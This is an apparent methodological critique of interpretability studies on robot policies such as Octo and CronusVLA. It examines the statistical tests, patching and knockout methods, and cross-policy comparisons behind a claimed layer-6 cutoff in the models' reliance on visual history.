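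Bootstrap samples have to follow the structure of the data. *CriticHack* (2026) compares robot policies trained with two different reward models, with three training runs for each. Its bootstrap draws training runs first and then trials within each run, so the interval reflects variation between runs as well as between trials.

Liao and Cao's confidence intervals for CronusVLA may rest on only three runs, which is very few for a bootstrap. They report that reliance on history falls from 0.050 with the current frame visible (interval 0.0479 to 0.0534) to 0.036 with the frame black (interval 0.0354 to 0.0359). The second interval is too narrow to reflect ordinary variation between frame pairs, and both look like bootstraps over the averages of the three seeds. A 95 percent interval computed that way runs from the lowest average to the highest, because the chance of drawing the lowest value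 three times in a row is 1/27, or 3.7 percent, which exceeds the 2.5 percent cut off at each end. If the seeds are independent and their averages vary symmetrically around the true value, that range contains the true value only 75 percent of the time. The fall is still much larger than the spread between seeds.

For Octo, five seeds of 60 pairs each gave average gaps at layer 4 of 0.037, 0.009, 0.023, 0.047 and 0.054. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, five independent seeds would all have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so the signs alone do not pass the usual 5 percent threshold. A t-test, which also uses the sizes of the gaps, gives p ≈ 0.014. Both calculations assume independent seeds. Seeds that share frame pairs tend to agree even when the result would not hold for new pairs.

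### The permutation test

For example, four frame pairs might have gaps of +0.08, +0.05, +0.03 and −0.02, which average 0.035. If blacking out the current frame made no difference, chance would decide which of a pair's two measurements was larger, so each gap could just as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 16 ways to assign signs to the four gaps. Only the observed assignment and the all-positive one give an average of at least 0.035, so the one-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

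Liao and Cao pooled the 300 gaps from their five seeds and assigned signs at random 5,000 times. They report p = 0.0004 at layer 4, which corresponds to two of the 5,000 averages being at least as large as the observed one. At layer 6, almost half of the averages were at least as large as the observed one, giving p = 0.49. The observed average there was almost exactly zero, so a two-sided test would have given a p-value near 1. The published test must therefore be one-sided, which means it cannot detect a negative gap.

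They also report p = 0.0000 at layer 0. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is impossible. The observed arrangement is one of the possible arrangements, so a valid p-value has to count it, as the formula for comparing a network with randomised copies does. Counting it gives p = 0.0002 at layer 0 and 0.0006 at layer 4. The correction hardly matters here, but it does when researchers run many tests. Without it, with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations each, Phipson and Smyth would expect about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene had an effect, and no adjustment for multiple testing would remove them.

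Repeated frame pairs are a bigger problem for the layer 4 result. The set has only 250 pairs, so at least 50 of the 300 gaps must come from a pair already in the sample. If each seed drew its 60 pairs at random, the sample would contain about 187 different pairs. In the worst case, where a repeated pair always gives the same gap, the p-value at layer 4 would then rise from 0.0006 to about 0.01. If all five seeds used the same 60 pairs, it would rise to about 0.07. New noise and new donors make the repeats partly independent, so the true values are probably lower. *Multi-level block permutation* describes the remedy of flipping the signs of dependent observations together. All gaps from one pair, or preferably from one recording, would then receive the same random sign.

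Liao and Cao call their checks "three independent significance routes", but all three use the same 250 pairs. The bootstrap and the permutation test are also closely related, since both compare an average with the spread of the gaps around it. If those pairs were unusual, all three checks would support a result that does not hold elsewhere.

The checks can also agree when the correction is biased. If the noise floor for black frames were too low by 0.02, every corrected gap would be too high by 0.02. Results would still agree across seeds, the interval would be just as narrow around the wrong value, and adding more pairs would lower the p-value without removing the error.

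### Significant at one layer but not at another

A significant gap at layer 4 and a non-significant one at layer 6 do not by themselves show that the layers differ. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) examined 513 articles from leading journals for this inference. In 157 of them, researchers had reason to compare two effects, and in 79 of those they compared significance levels instead of testing the difference. One common version treats an effect as specific to a brain area because it is significant there and not elsewhere, which closely resembles treating an effect as specific to a layer.

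Readers make the same inference even when the researchers do not. Engel and Burton (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for fMRI Activation Maps*, showed students brain maps with the significant areas in colour. In two surveys, 83 and 94 percent believed that a coloured area was reliably more active than an uncoloured one, although the maps did not contain enough information to tell. When the map instead showed which areas differed significantly from a reference area, the error rate fell to 12 percent. A plot of each layer's difference from layer 4 would show the same kind of comparison for a policy.

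Liao and Cao conclude that only a fully black frame makes Octo rely more on history, because the gap at layer 4 was significant for black frames (0.043) but not for heavily obscured ones (0.019). The two gaps differ by 0.024. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.018, so it would not be significant. But the estimates share the same unobstructed baseline, which probably makes them correlated, and a correlation above roughly 0.54 would make the difference significant. The published numbers are not enough to tell whether heavy and full obstruction differ in their effect.

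Their cutoff has a related problem. It is the first layer whose interval includes zero, so it depends on the amount of data. With 40 pairs instead of 200, the intervals would be about 2.2 times as wide. If the estimates stayed the same, the interval at layer 4 would then include zero, and the cutoff would move from layer 6 to layer 4.

The right test subtracts the layer 6 gap from the layer 4 gap for each pair and checks whether the average difference is zero. The published averages differ by 0.059, and their intervals imply standard errors of about 0.013 and 0.009. The standard error of the difference depends on how the two gaps correlate across pairs, but it cannot exceed the sum of those errors, about 0.022. Even at that maximum, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.015 to 0.103, so the gap does fall between these layers. All five seeds also show a fall, with differences of 0.038,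 0.004, 0.010, 0.055 and 0.062, but their average is only 0.034, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Showing that a gap is small enough to ignore

Liao and Cao describe the gap at layer 6 as "a statistical zero, not merely a small number". A p-value of 0.49 cannot establish this, because a small or noisy sample could give a similar value even if the gap were substantial. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain equivalence testing, the standard way to test whether an effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, $\Delta$, and runs two one-sided tests, one against effects of $+\Delta$ or more and the other against effects of $-\Delta$ or less. If both tests reject at the 5 percent level, the effect is negligible by that standard. This is equivalent to the 90 percent confidence interval lying entirely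 between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

At layer 6, the 90 percent interval runs from about −0.020 to 0.011. If the smallest gap that matters is half the layer 4 gap, $\Delta$ is 0.027 and layer 6 passes. If it is a third, $\Delta$ is 0.018 and layer 6 narrowly fails, because the interval extends to −0.020. But a negative gap would mean less reliance on history when the frame is black. If only greater reliance matters, the relevant limit is 0.011, which is about a fifth of the layer 4 gap, or a quarter after undoing the shrinkage from subtracting the noise floor. The data therefore support the claim that any gap at layer 6 is small, but not that it is exactly zero. Even if the true gap were zero, layer 6 would need about 1,500 pairs for an 80 percent chance of passing with $\Delta$ set to 0.010.

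The bound needs a justification from outside the data. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that weakens muscles. If acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to explain the weakness, a bound of 0.1 is cautious enough to rule that explanation out. For a robot policy, the bound could be the smallest change in predicted movement that affects whether a grasp succeeds. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting bounds in advance, because anyone who has already seen the interval can choose bounds that contain it.

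### Testing many layers

Liao and Cao test six layers. If none had a gap, and the tests were independent with a 5 percent false-positive rate each, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent. Testing all 12 of Octo's layers would raise it to 46 percent. Holm's method controls this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Kim and colleagues applied it to eight hypotheses. For four of them, all 12 scenes pointed in the same direction, which has a one-sided probability of 1/4,096. The adjustment raised the p-value to only 0.002.

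Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, but Holm's method does not take advantage of this. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, a study of brain recordings, uses a sign-flip test that does. To apply the test to layers, a researcher would randomly choose frame pairs, flip the sign of each chosen pair's gaps at all layers together, compute a t-value at each layer, and record the largest. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher would count a layer as significant only if its t-value in the unflipped data exceeded 95 percent of the recorded maxima.

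Such corrections protect against finding gaps that do not exist. For a cutoff, missing a real gap matters more, because a gap missed at a deep layer puts the cutoff too early. Stricter thresholds make this more likely, as does Liao and Cao's requirement that all three checks agree. An equivalence test avoids this problem because the researcher has to show that the gap is small at every layer beyond the cutoff. It needs no correction for multiple tests because every layer has to pass. With a bound of 0.027, layers 6, 8 and 11 all pass.

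Liao and Cao did not patch layer 5, so the tests show only that the fall occurs somewhere between layers 4 and 6. To get an interval for the cutoff itself, a researcher can define the cutoff by the size of the gap, for example as the first layer where the gap is below 0.018, and recompute it for each bootstrap sample.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Liao and Cao fixed their set of frame pairs before the analysis and published a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the set. This prevents them from dropping inconvenient pairs later. The hash does not fix the layers, the noise correction, the main comparison or the size of gap that counts as negligible, and each of these choices can affect the result. *Auditing a Learned Simulator* gives an example from robotics. Its headline finding was that a published simulator predicted worse than assuming no change, but this held under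 only one of four ways of averaging the error. The project withdrew that finding and eight other claims, and also discovered that it had wrongly called one of its decision rules pre-registered.

*CriticHack* fixes its main comparison before the first robot trial. Kim and colleagues fixed their models, hypotheses and tests before opening the final data, but say they did so internally rather than registering the plan publicly. An internal plan still limits the researchers' choices, although outsiders cannot check it.

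Testing new frame pairs provides evidence that further tests on the original pairs cannot. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes patching experiments that began with 50 input pairs and later grew to 100. Of 119 tests comparing the earlier and later results, five were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about six. The largest effect in each experiment typically changed by only 0.010. Liao and Cao could easily do the same, because their experiments run on a single consumer graphics card and their 250 pairs are a tiny sample of a 387-gigabyte collection of robot recordings.

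## Whether the located layer depends on the method

Testing new frame pairs can show that a patching result repeats, but not that a different method would identify the same layer. A localisation claim is method-specific if the reported layer changes with the technique while the policy and its inputs stay the same. The reported layer can depend on the intervention, the donor, the metric that summarises the change in the action, and how many layers the researcher alters at once.

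Two methods can disagree because one of them is wrong, as when a fast approximation is inaccurate, or because they measure different things, in which case both can be right. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes the place where information takes effect during a run, which activation patching can find, from the weights that are the source of a behaviour. These can be in different layers.

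Liao and Cao answer this objection by arguing that activation patching and attention knockout are distinct interventions that agree on a cutoff at layer 6, but their published numbers support only part of this argument.

### What patching and knockout measure

Liao and Cao patch a layer by replacing the 256 history tokens at its input with a donor's. That layer and all later ones then process the donor's history, so the effect tends to shrink with depth simply because fewer layers remain. A policy that used its history equally in all 12 layers would still show half the effect at layer 6. In Octo, the figure was 11 to 22 percent, depending on the noise correction, so the method alone does not explain the early decline.

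The knockout stops the readout tokens, which feed Octo's action head, from attending to the history tokens. The paper describes doing this "at each layer" and reports one value per layer. This probably means that each run blocked attention at one layer, but the paper never states this outright.

Patching and blocking one layer at a time can give different results. Suppose the readout tokens receive one unit of influence from the history in each of layers 0 to 5 and none after that. Patching gives an effect of 6 at layer 0, 3 at layer 3 and 0 at layer 6, while blocking gives 1 at each of layers 0 to 5 and 0 from layer 6 on. The curves have different shapes but reach 0 at the same layer. Now suppose the readout tokens receive the same information at layers 2 and 5, and either reading is enough. Blocking a single layer changes nothing, because the other layer still supplies the information.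 Patching at layer 0 does have an effect, because it replaces the information for both readings.

The methods also differ in which routes they affect. In Octo, history can reach the readout tokens indirectly, because the current frame's tokens can attend to the history tokens and the readout tokens can attend to the current frame's tokens. Patching changes the information passed along this indirect route, but Liao and Cao's knockout does not block it.

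Finally, a knockout removes information but also increases the influence of the tokens that remain. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes setting the attention weights on the blocked tokens to zero and scaling up the remaining weights so that they again sum to one. Suppose a readout token gives 30 percent of its attention to history tokens with an average value of 2 and 70 percent to other tokens with an average value of 5, so the result is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1. Patching in a donor's history with an average value of 2.1 changes the result by only 0.03. A knockout moves all the attention to the other tokens and changes the result to 5, a shift of 0.9. A knockout therefore also detects what all histories have in common, which patching misses because it detects only differences between two histories.

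### Is there a cutoff at layer 6 under both methods?

The table gives Liao and Cao's results for Octo. The gap is how much more the intervention changes the action when the current frame is black than when it is visible.

| Layer | Patching gap | 95% interval | Knockout gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.085 to 0.168 | 0.323 | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.052 to 0.129 | 0.313 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
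| 4 | 0.054 | 0.028 to 0.079 | 0.137 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| 6 | −0.005 | −0.023 to 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.008 | −0.005 to 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| 11 | 0.003 | −0.010 to 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

Liao and Cao define the cutoff as the first layer whose interval includes zero. That is layer 6 with patching, but with knockout no layer's interval includes zero, so there is no cutoff by their definition.

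They also write that the knockout gap "drops roughly sevenfold at L6", but this is true only relative to layers 0 and 2. From layer 4 to layer 6, the gap falls threefold, from 0.137 to 0.045. The largest drop between neighbouring tested layers is from layer 2 to layer 4 under knockout, but from layer 4 to layer 6 under patching.

Liao and Cao call the gap that remains after layer 6 expected, because with a black frame the readout changes whenever any history key is removed. This restates the finding more than it explains it. The shift in attention may explain the gap. If a black frame raises the share of attention on the history tokens from 30 to 50 percent in the example above, the knockout's effect grows from 0.9 to 1.5, even though the history's content is the same. The gap would then be 0.6 under knockout and 0.02 under patching. Sampling noise could also leave a roughly constant gap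 if the actions vary more when the frame is black and the correction does not remove the difference.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the history tokens with their average over many scenes instead of blocking them. The readout tokens could still attend to the history tokens, but those tokens would contain nothing specific to the current scene. If the late gap disappeared, the knockout would have mostly measured the effect of displaced attention.

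The two methods agree on where most of the gap disappears. With linear interpolation between the tested layers, half of the layer 0 gap is gone by a depth of 3.5 under patching and 3.7 under knockout, and three quarters is gone by 4.8 and 5.2. Nine tenths is gone by 5.4 under patching, but at least 13 percent remains at every depth under knockout. Both methods therefore support Liao and Cao's advice to add new information early in the network, but only patching supports their claim that the readout cuts its dependence on history at layer 6.

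### When blocking attention causes its own damage

The result of a knockout experiment on a robot policy can depend heavily on which tokens and how many layers the researcher blocks. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention in $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA while the models controlled simulated robots. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ normally succeeded in 93.5 percent of 200 episodes. When they blocked attention from its action tokens to all text at every layer, success fell to 39 percent. When they blocked it in only a few neighbouring layers at a time, success stayed close to normal whichever layers they chose. Information from the text can probably reach the action tokens at several depths, so a researcher who ran only the second experiment might conclude that the action tokens do not need the text.

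Blocking the words of the instruction at all layers left success at 86 percent, but blocking only the start marker and the final line break reduced it to 57.5 percent. The policy may use these two tokens as a place to put spare attention, in which case blocking them would disturb it for reasons unrelated to language. The two tokens may also have collected information from the instruction, since tokens in $\pi_{0.5}$'s backbone can attend to one another in both directions. Patching in their activations from a run with another instruction would distinguish the two explanations, because the tokens would still be there to take spare attention, but any instruction information they carried would come from the other run.

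Another result is hard to explain if knockouts only remove information. Blocking attention between image and text tokens in the backbone reduced success on LIBERO-10 to zero, but combining this with the 39 percent intervention raised it to 71.5 percent. Text tokens that have received nothing from the image are probably unlike any that the action expert saw in training. They may make its actions worse, in which case blocking them helps. The combination was not better than both single interventions on any of the other three task sets.

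*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a gentler intervention. It still lets each token attend to itself and to the first token of the text, where language models often put spare attention, so that the model keeps working fairly normally.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, use another safeguard by blocking connections that should not matter. They studied Laya, a 28-layer text model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names to the wrong descriptions, one version of the model still followed the name in 66.9 percent of cases. A marker token in front of each option collects the information used to score that option. Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut the share to 16.2 percent, while accuracy on unaltered questions hardly changed (90.0 against 90.3 percent). Blocking the markers'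 attention to the question, the other options or the text had no effect, so the drop was specific to the names. Liao and Cao report no such control for Octo.

Khan and colleagues also patched the markers with activations from runs with the correct names, which began to undo the swap's effect at layer 16. Markers patched much earlier would still receive information from the wrong names in later layers, so patching them works only once most of that information has been transferred. The effect of patching markers therefore rises at about the depth where the effect of patching names would fall. The two methods support each other here because Khan and colleagues can explain how the results should relate.

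### Activation patching and its fast approximation

Patching every layer and token separately takes a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the network's gradient, which gives the change in the output per small change in each activation. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested the estimate on robot policies. They altered the instructions given to $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 and looked for the layers of the action expert where the change mattered. Let $L(a)$ be the error in the predicted flow-matching direction, measured against the recorded movement, when the policy runs on the altered instruction with activation $a$ at layer $\ell$. If the altered instruction produces the activation $\tilde{a}_\ell$ and the original instruction produces $a_\ell$, patching in the original activation has the effect

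$$\text{exact effect} = L(a_\ell) - L(\tilde{a}_\ell).$$

Attribution patching replaces the extra run with a straight-line estimate:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_\ell - \tilde{a}_\ell)^\top\, \nabla L(\tilde{a}_\ell).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all layers and tokens.

Attribution patching gives a good estimate if the output changes at a steady rate between the two activations. Suppose a policy's sideways movement is $4\tanh(a)$ cm, where $a$ is −3 for "left" and +3 for "right". Patching from one to the other moves the prediction by almost 8 cm. But the curve is nearly flat at −3, with a slope of 0.039 cm per unit, so attribution patching multiplies the 6-unit change in $a$ by 0.039 and estimates about 0.24 cm. The estimate can even have the wrong sign if the error rises at first between the two activations and then falls below its starting value.

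Wulff and Cangelosi drew 10,000 time steps at random from the about 101,000 in 378 recorded LIBERO-10 episodes. They altered the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction. They then compared the two methods on selected layers.

| | GR00T N1.7 | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
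|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the effects (Pearson) | 0.946 | 0.089 |
| Correlation between their ranks (Spearman) | 0.972 | 0.097 |

The published p-values imply that the correlation for $\pi_{0.5}$ was computed from about 63 combinations of layer and alteration. If these were independent, the correlation's 95 percent interval would be about −0.16 to 0.33, far below the value for GR00T. Attribution patching was therefore a good substitute in GR00T but nearly useless in $\pi_{0.5}$.

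The failure was worst for directional words. In $\pi_{0.5}$, attribution patching gave them the largest positive effect of any alteration, whereas activation patching gave a negative effect. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the attribution patching estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects from activation patching were between −0.05 and −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that the cause is a threshold or saturation, as in the example above. Directional words don't account for the whole failure, because without them the rank correlation rose to 0.251 but the ordinary correlation only to 0.097.

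Since $L$ is an error, restoring the original activation should normally lower it, so the effect should be negative. Activation patching gave this expected sign for directional words. By Wulff and Cangelosi's formula, negative values are the normal case, so the negative estimates in late layers don't need the explanation they give, which is compensation by other parts of the network. The positive estimates in early layers are puzzling, unless the plots use the opposite sign.

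The check is also weaker because Wulff and Cangelosi used attribution patching to pick the layers on which to run activation patching. This saves computing time, but in $\pi_{0.5}$, where the estimate is unreliable, an important layer may have had a low estimate and never been tested exactly. Their finding that $\pi_{0.5}$ processes language in its earliest and some later layers is therefore less secure than their finding that GR00T does so mainly in its early layers. Exact patching at every layer on a few hundred steps would be a better check than an estimate on 10,000, particularly because all the steps come from the same ten tasks.

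Wulff and Cangelosi also compared activations directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities between examples, and a value of 1 means the patterns match. In GR00T, reversed directions had some of the largest estimated effects on the action but hardly changed CKA. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that directional words have similar representations, so a small change in activations leads to a large change in movement. CKA may also have changed little because it subtracts the average activation first, so adding the same shift to every example leaves it at exactly 1, even if the action depends on that shift. A layer with little change in CKA may therefore still be decisive for the action. They did not find a clear mismatch between CKA and the estimated effects in $\pi_{0.5}$.

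### The donor, the altered input and the metric

In language models, the way researchers alter the input can determine whether they find a location at all. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of altering the input to find the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Adding strong random noise to the name of a landmark gave a clear peak around layer 16, while replacing the landmark with another one gave hardly any peak. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

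Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise partly breaks the model. In a related task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step, normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Exchanging the names preserved the normal pattern, so Zhang and Nanda recommend exchanges where possible. Liao and Cao's black frame is closer to noise than to an exchange, because a robot rarely records one. Covering the current view with an image from another scene would test whether the cutoff depends on the frame being black.

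The choice of donor can decide a result in advance. Liao and Cao also blacked out Octo's current frame and injected activations from the scene's own previous frame at layer 4. The action did not move back towards normal, and they conclude that Octo's history pathway is "content-blind". But Octo's history tokens cannot attend to the current frame, so blacking it out leaves them unchanged. If Liao and Cao wrote the injected activations into the history positions, as in their other patching runs, they replaced those positions' activations with identical ones, and the action could not have recovered regardless of how Octo uses its history.

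Metrics can hide effects too. Zhang and Nanda warn against measuring the probability of the correct answer, because it cannot fall below zero. In one experiment it was already only 0.03 in the altered run, so an attention head that lowers it further was almost impossible to detect. The distance between actions has a similar blind spot, because it ignores direction. A directional measure is

$$s = \frac{(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{x})^\top(\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{x})}{\|\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{x}\|^2},$$

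where $\mathbf{x}$ is the unpatched action, $\mathbf{y}$ the patched action, and $\mathbf{d}$ the action with the donor's history from the start. Suppose the donor's history would move the gripper 4 cm to the right, and patching moves it 1 cm to the right and 3 cm forward. The distance is 3.2 cm, but $s$ is only 0.25. A layer can therefore have a large effect by distance and a small one by direction. Liao and Cao found a modest shift towards the donor's action when they injected history before the cutoff, but did not publish a directional curve for all layers.

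The result also depends on how many layers are patched at once. When Zhang and Nanda patched 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peaks were respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the single-layer effects. A joint patch may stop altered information from flowing between the patched layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. A peak from a five-layer window is therefore evidence about the whole window, not about its middle layer.

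### When other components compensate

If removing a component has little effect, the component may be unimportant, or others may have compensated for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a language model made another layer compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads in several models, but the compensation was incomplete and varied a good deal.

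Because of such backups, the measured effect of a route depends on the direction of patching. Suppose two routes carry the cup's position and either is enough for the correct movement. A correct movement scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If the researcher starts from a normal run and corrupts route A, route B still supplies the position and the score stays at 1, so the measured effect of A is 0. If the researcher starts from a run with both routes corrupted and restores A, the score rises from 0 to 1, so the measured effect of A is 1.

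Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

$Y(a)$ is the output for the normal input, $Y(a')$ is the output for the altered input, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output for the normal input with the component's activation taken from the altered input. In the example, the term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Adding this to the effect of restoring the component, which is 1, gives the effect of corrupting the component, which is 0.

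Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of language models by both effects. On a task where the two inputs differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings correlated at 0.996. With less similar inputs, the correlation was about 0.5 on two tasks in GPT-2 small and as low as 0.10 in a larger model. Their proof explains this pattern by showing that the interaction is limited by how far the patch moves the component's activation, how far the altered input moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. More similar inputs therefore make the two directions agree better, but they also produce smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

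The effects of single components may not add up to their combined effect. Replacing the activations of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small lowered its score on the task with two names by 3.68, but replacing the activations of only the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered it by more.

Liao and Cao patched in one direction only, putting a donor's history into an otherwise normal run. They could also run Octo with the donor's previous frame and restore the original history tokens at layer 6. If Octo reads almost all its information about history before that layer, the restoration should hardly change the action. A large change would mean that later layers can still use the history tokens, and that the original patching missed this because the information had already been copied elsewhere.

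### Activations the network never normally produces

Patching can also create combinations of activations that do not occur in ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. The same happens with almost any other shape if the researcher patches enough examples.

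Such activations undermine a localisation claim if they trigger a computation that the network does not normally perform, but they are harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a patch along a single direction can trigger such a computation. The direction can combine one component that differs between inputs but does not affect the output with another that affects the output but is normally inactive. The patch then produces the expected answer through a path that the model never uses on its own.

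Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect misleading patches, which succeed only by relying on a hidden pathway. They planted pathways in four language models that were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so they knew which patches depended on them. A common check measures how far a patched activation lies from normal ones. On a task about pronouns, distance to the nearest normal activation identified the misleading patches with a score of only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, because these patches tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones were.

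Liu and Chen had more success with a test further along the network. They limited the values of later neurons to the range seen in normal runs with the same output and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying misleading successes when the hidden pathway pushed single neurons out of their range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

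In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 percent in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had optimised a direction to produce the desired answer while excluding the genuine one. The danger seems greatest when an algorithm searches for a patch that works. Liao and Cao did not use such a search, and they took each donor token from a real run.

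The mixture in their runs is still unusual. A donor's history may show a sink while the current frame shows a table, and Octo's training videos contain no such jump. Some of the effect at early layers could come from this mismatch rather than from the donor's content. Taking the donor from another moment in the same recording would reduce the problem. Applying Liu and Chen's range test to the layers after the patch would show whether the mismatch still pushes neurons outside their normal range.

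### A rule for agreement

Two methods can give highly correlated results and still disagree about whether there is a cutoff. Across the six tested layers, Liao and Cao's patching and knockout gaps have a correlation of 0.97, higher than the 0.946 between Wulff and Cangelosi's two methods in GR00T. Yet by Liao and Cao's definition, only one of their curves has a cutoff. Curves that start high and end low tend to be highly correlated, so researchers need a stricter standard for agreement, chosen before they see the results.

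The two methods should measure the same quantity before their results are compared. To match patching, the knockout should block attention to the history tokens from layer $\ell$ through the last layer, not only at layer $\ell$. This should include attention from the current frame's tokens, since patching affects that route too. Dividing each curve by its value at layer 0 then expresses both as the share of the effect that remains.

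Both methods should cover every layer, using the same frame pairs and noise correction. Testing only the layers that one method has already singled out would hide cases where the other method would single out a different layer. For Octo, this means adding the six layers that Liao and Cao skipped, including layer 5.

The tolerance has to be numerical. For example, a researcher might require the two cutoffs to lie within one layer of each other and the two curves to differ by no more than 0.10 at any layer. As with the equivalence test for a negligible gap, the 90 percent interval of each difference should lie inside the tolerance, so an interval too wide to fit counts as a failure to show agreement. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that one layer may be too strict for some networks, because blocking layers 16 to 19 reduced the use of names to 15.0 percent, and blocking layers 14 to 17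 reduced it to a similar 16.2 percent.

Liao and Cao's curves would fail the 0.10 tolerance. They nearly agree at layer 4, where 43 percent of the patching gap and 42 percent of the knockout gap remain. But at layer 2 the figures are 72 and 97 percent, and at layer 6 they are −4 and 14 percent. A knockout that matched the patching more closely might remove or enlarge these differences.

Writing down the expected result beforehand also guards against fitting an explanation to whatever result appears. Khan and colleagues recorded numerical predictions before each experiment, and 9 of the 12 they could score failed. They expected the model to read names in the first third of its layers, but found that it did so in the middle. If Liao and Cao had predicted a knockout gap of zero from layer 6 onward, the remaining gap of 0.045 would have counted against a shared cutoff. If they had instead predicted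 that displaced attention would leave a constant gap, and measured its size with a control, the same 0.045 could have supported a shared cutoff.

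## Whether a difference between policies is due to architecture

Even if patching and knockout agreed on a cutoff, the result would apply to only one policy. Liao and Cao also compared two policies and found that blacking out the current camera frame makes the previous frame matter more to Octo's action and less to CronusVLA's. They attribute this difference to architecture, the way a policy's components are built and connected. But two published policies usually differ in many other ways, and a measurement method may not work equally well on both.

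### Four claims of rising strength

A researcher who compares policies can make claims of very different strength. In the table, a checkpoint is one saved set of trained weights.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Two checkpoints differ | The same measurement on both, with a difference larger than the noise |
| The property is not the same in all architectures | One solid exception, and signs that each result is typical of its architecture |
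| Architecture causes the difference | Several training runs per architecture, with data, size and training procedure held fixed |
| A named class of architectures has the property | Many independently developed members of the class, and policies outside it for comparison |

Finding a property in one policy but not in another with a different architecture shows that not all architectures share it. But the comparison shows just as much about anything else that differs between the two policies. If one has 27 million parameters and the other 500 million, it also shows that the property is not the same at all sizes.

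The difference must also come from the architectures, not just from the training runs. Suppose that, in either architecture, a training run were equally likely to produce a policy that relied more on history without visual input or one that relied less. Two policies, one from each architecture, would then respond in opposite ways half the time, even though architecture made no difference. Researchers can rule this out only by training each architecture more than once.

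Claims about a class of policies require testing the most policies. If a researcher draws $k$ policies at random from a class and all of them have the property, the 95 percent lower bound on the share of the class that has it is $0.05^{1/k}$. If five out of five have it, the bound is 0.55, so almost half of the class could still lack the property. Raising the bound to 0.80 takes 14 policies that all have the property. Published policies often share a backbone or training data, so they provide less information than a random sample of the same size.

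### Opposite responses to a black frame

CronusVLA passes a summary of each past frame directly to its action head. Liao and Cao replaced this summary with a donor's in three runs of 80 frame pairs each. With the current frame visible, the replacement changed the action by 0.0498 on average, after noise correction. With the current frame blacked out, the change fell 28 percent to 0.0357. In Octo-Small, the smaller version of Octo, blacking out the frame instead raised the corrected effect at layer 4 by 62 percent, from 0.087 to 0.141. They conclude that Octo uses history as a backup when the current frame is missing, while CronusVLA uses it routinely. Because the effects differ in scale, they compare only the direction of the change in each policy.

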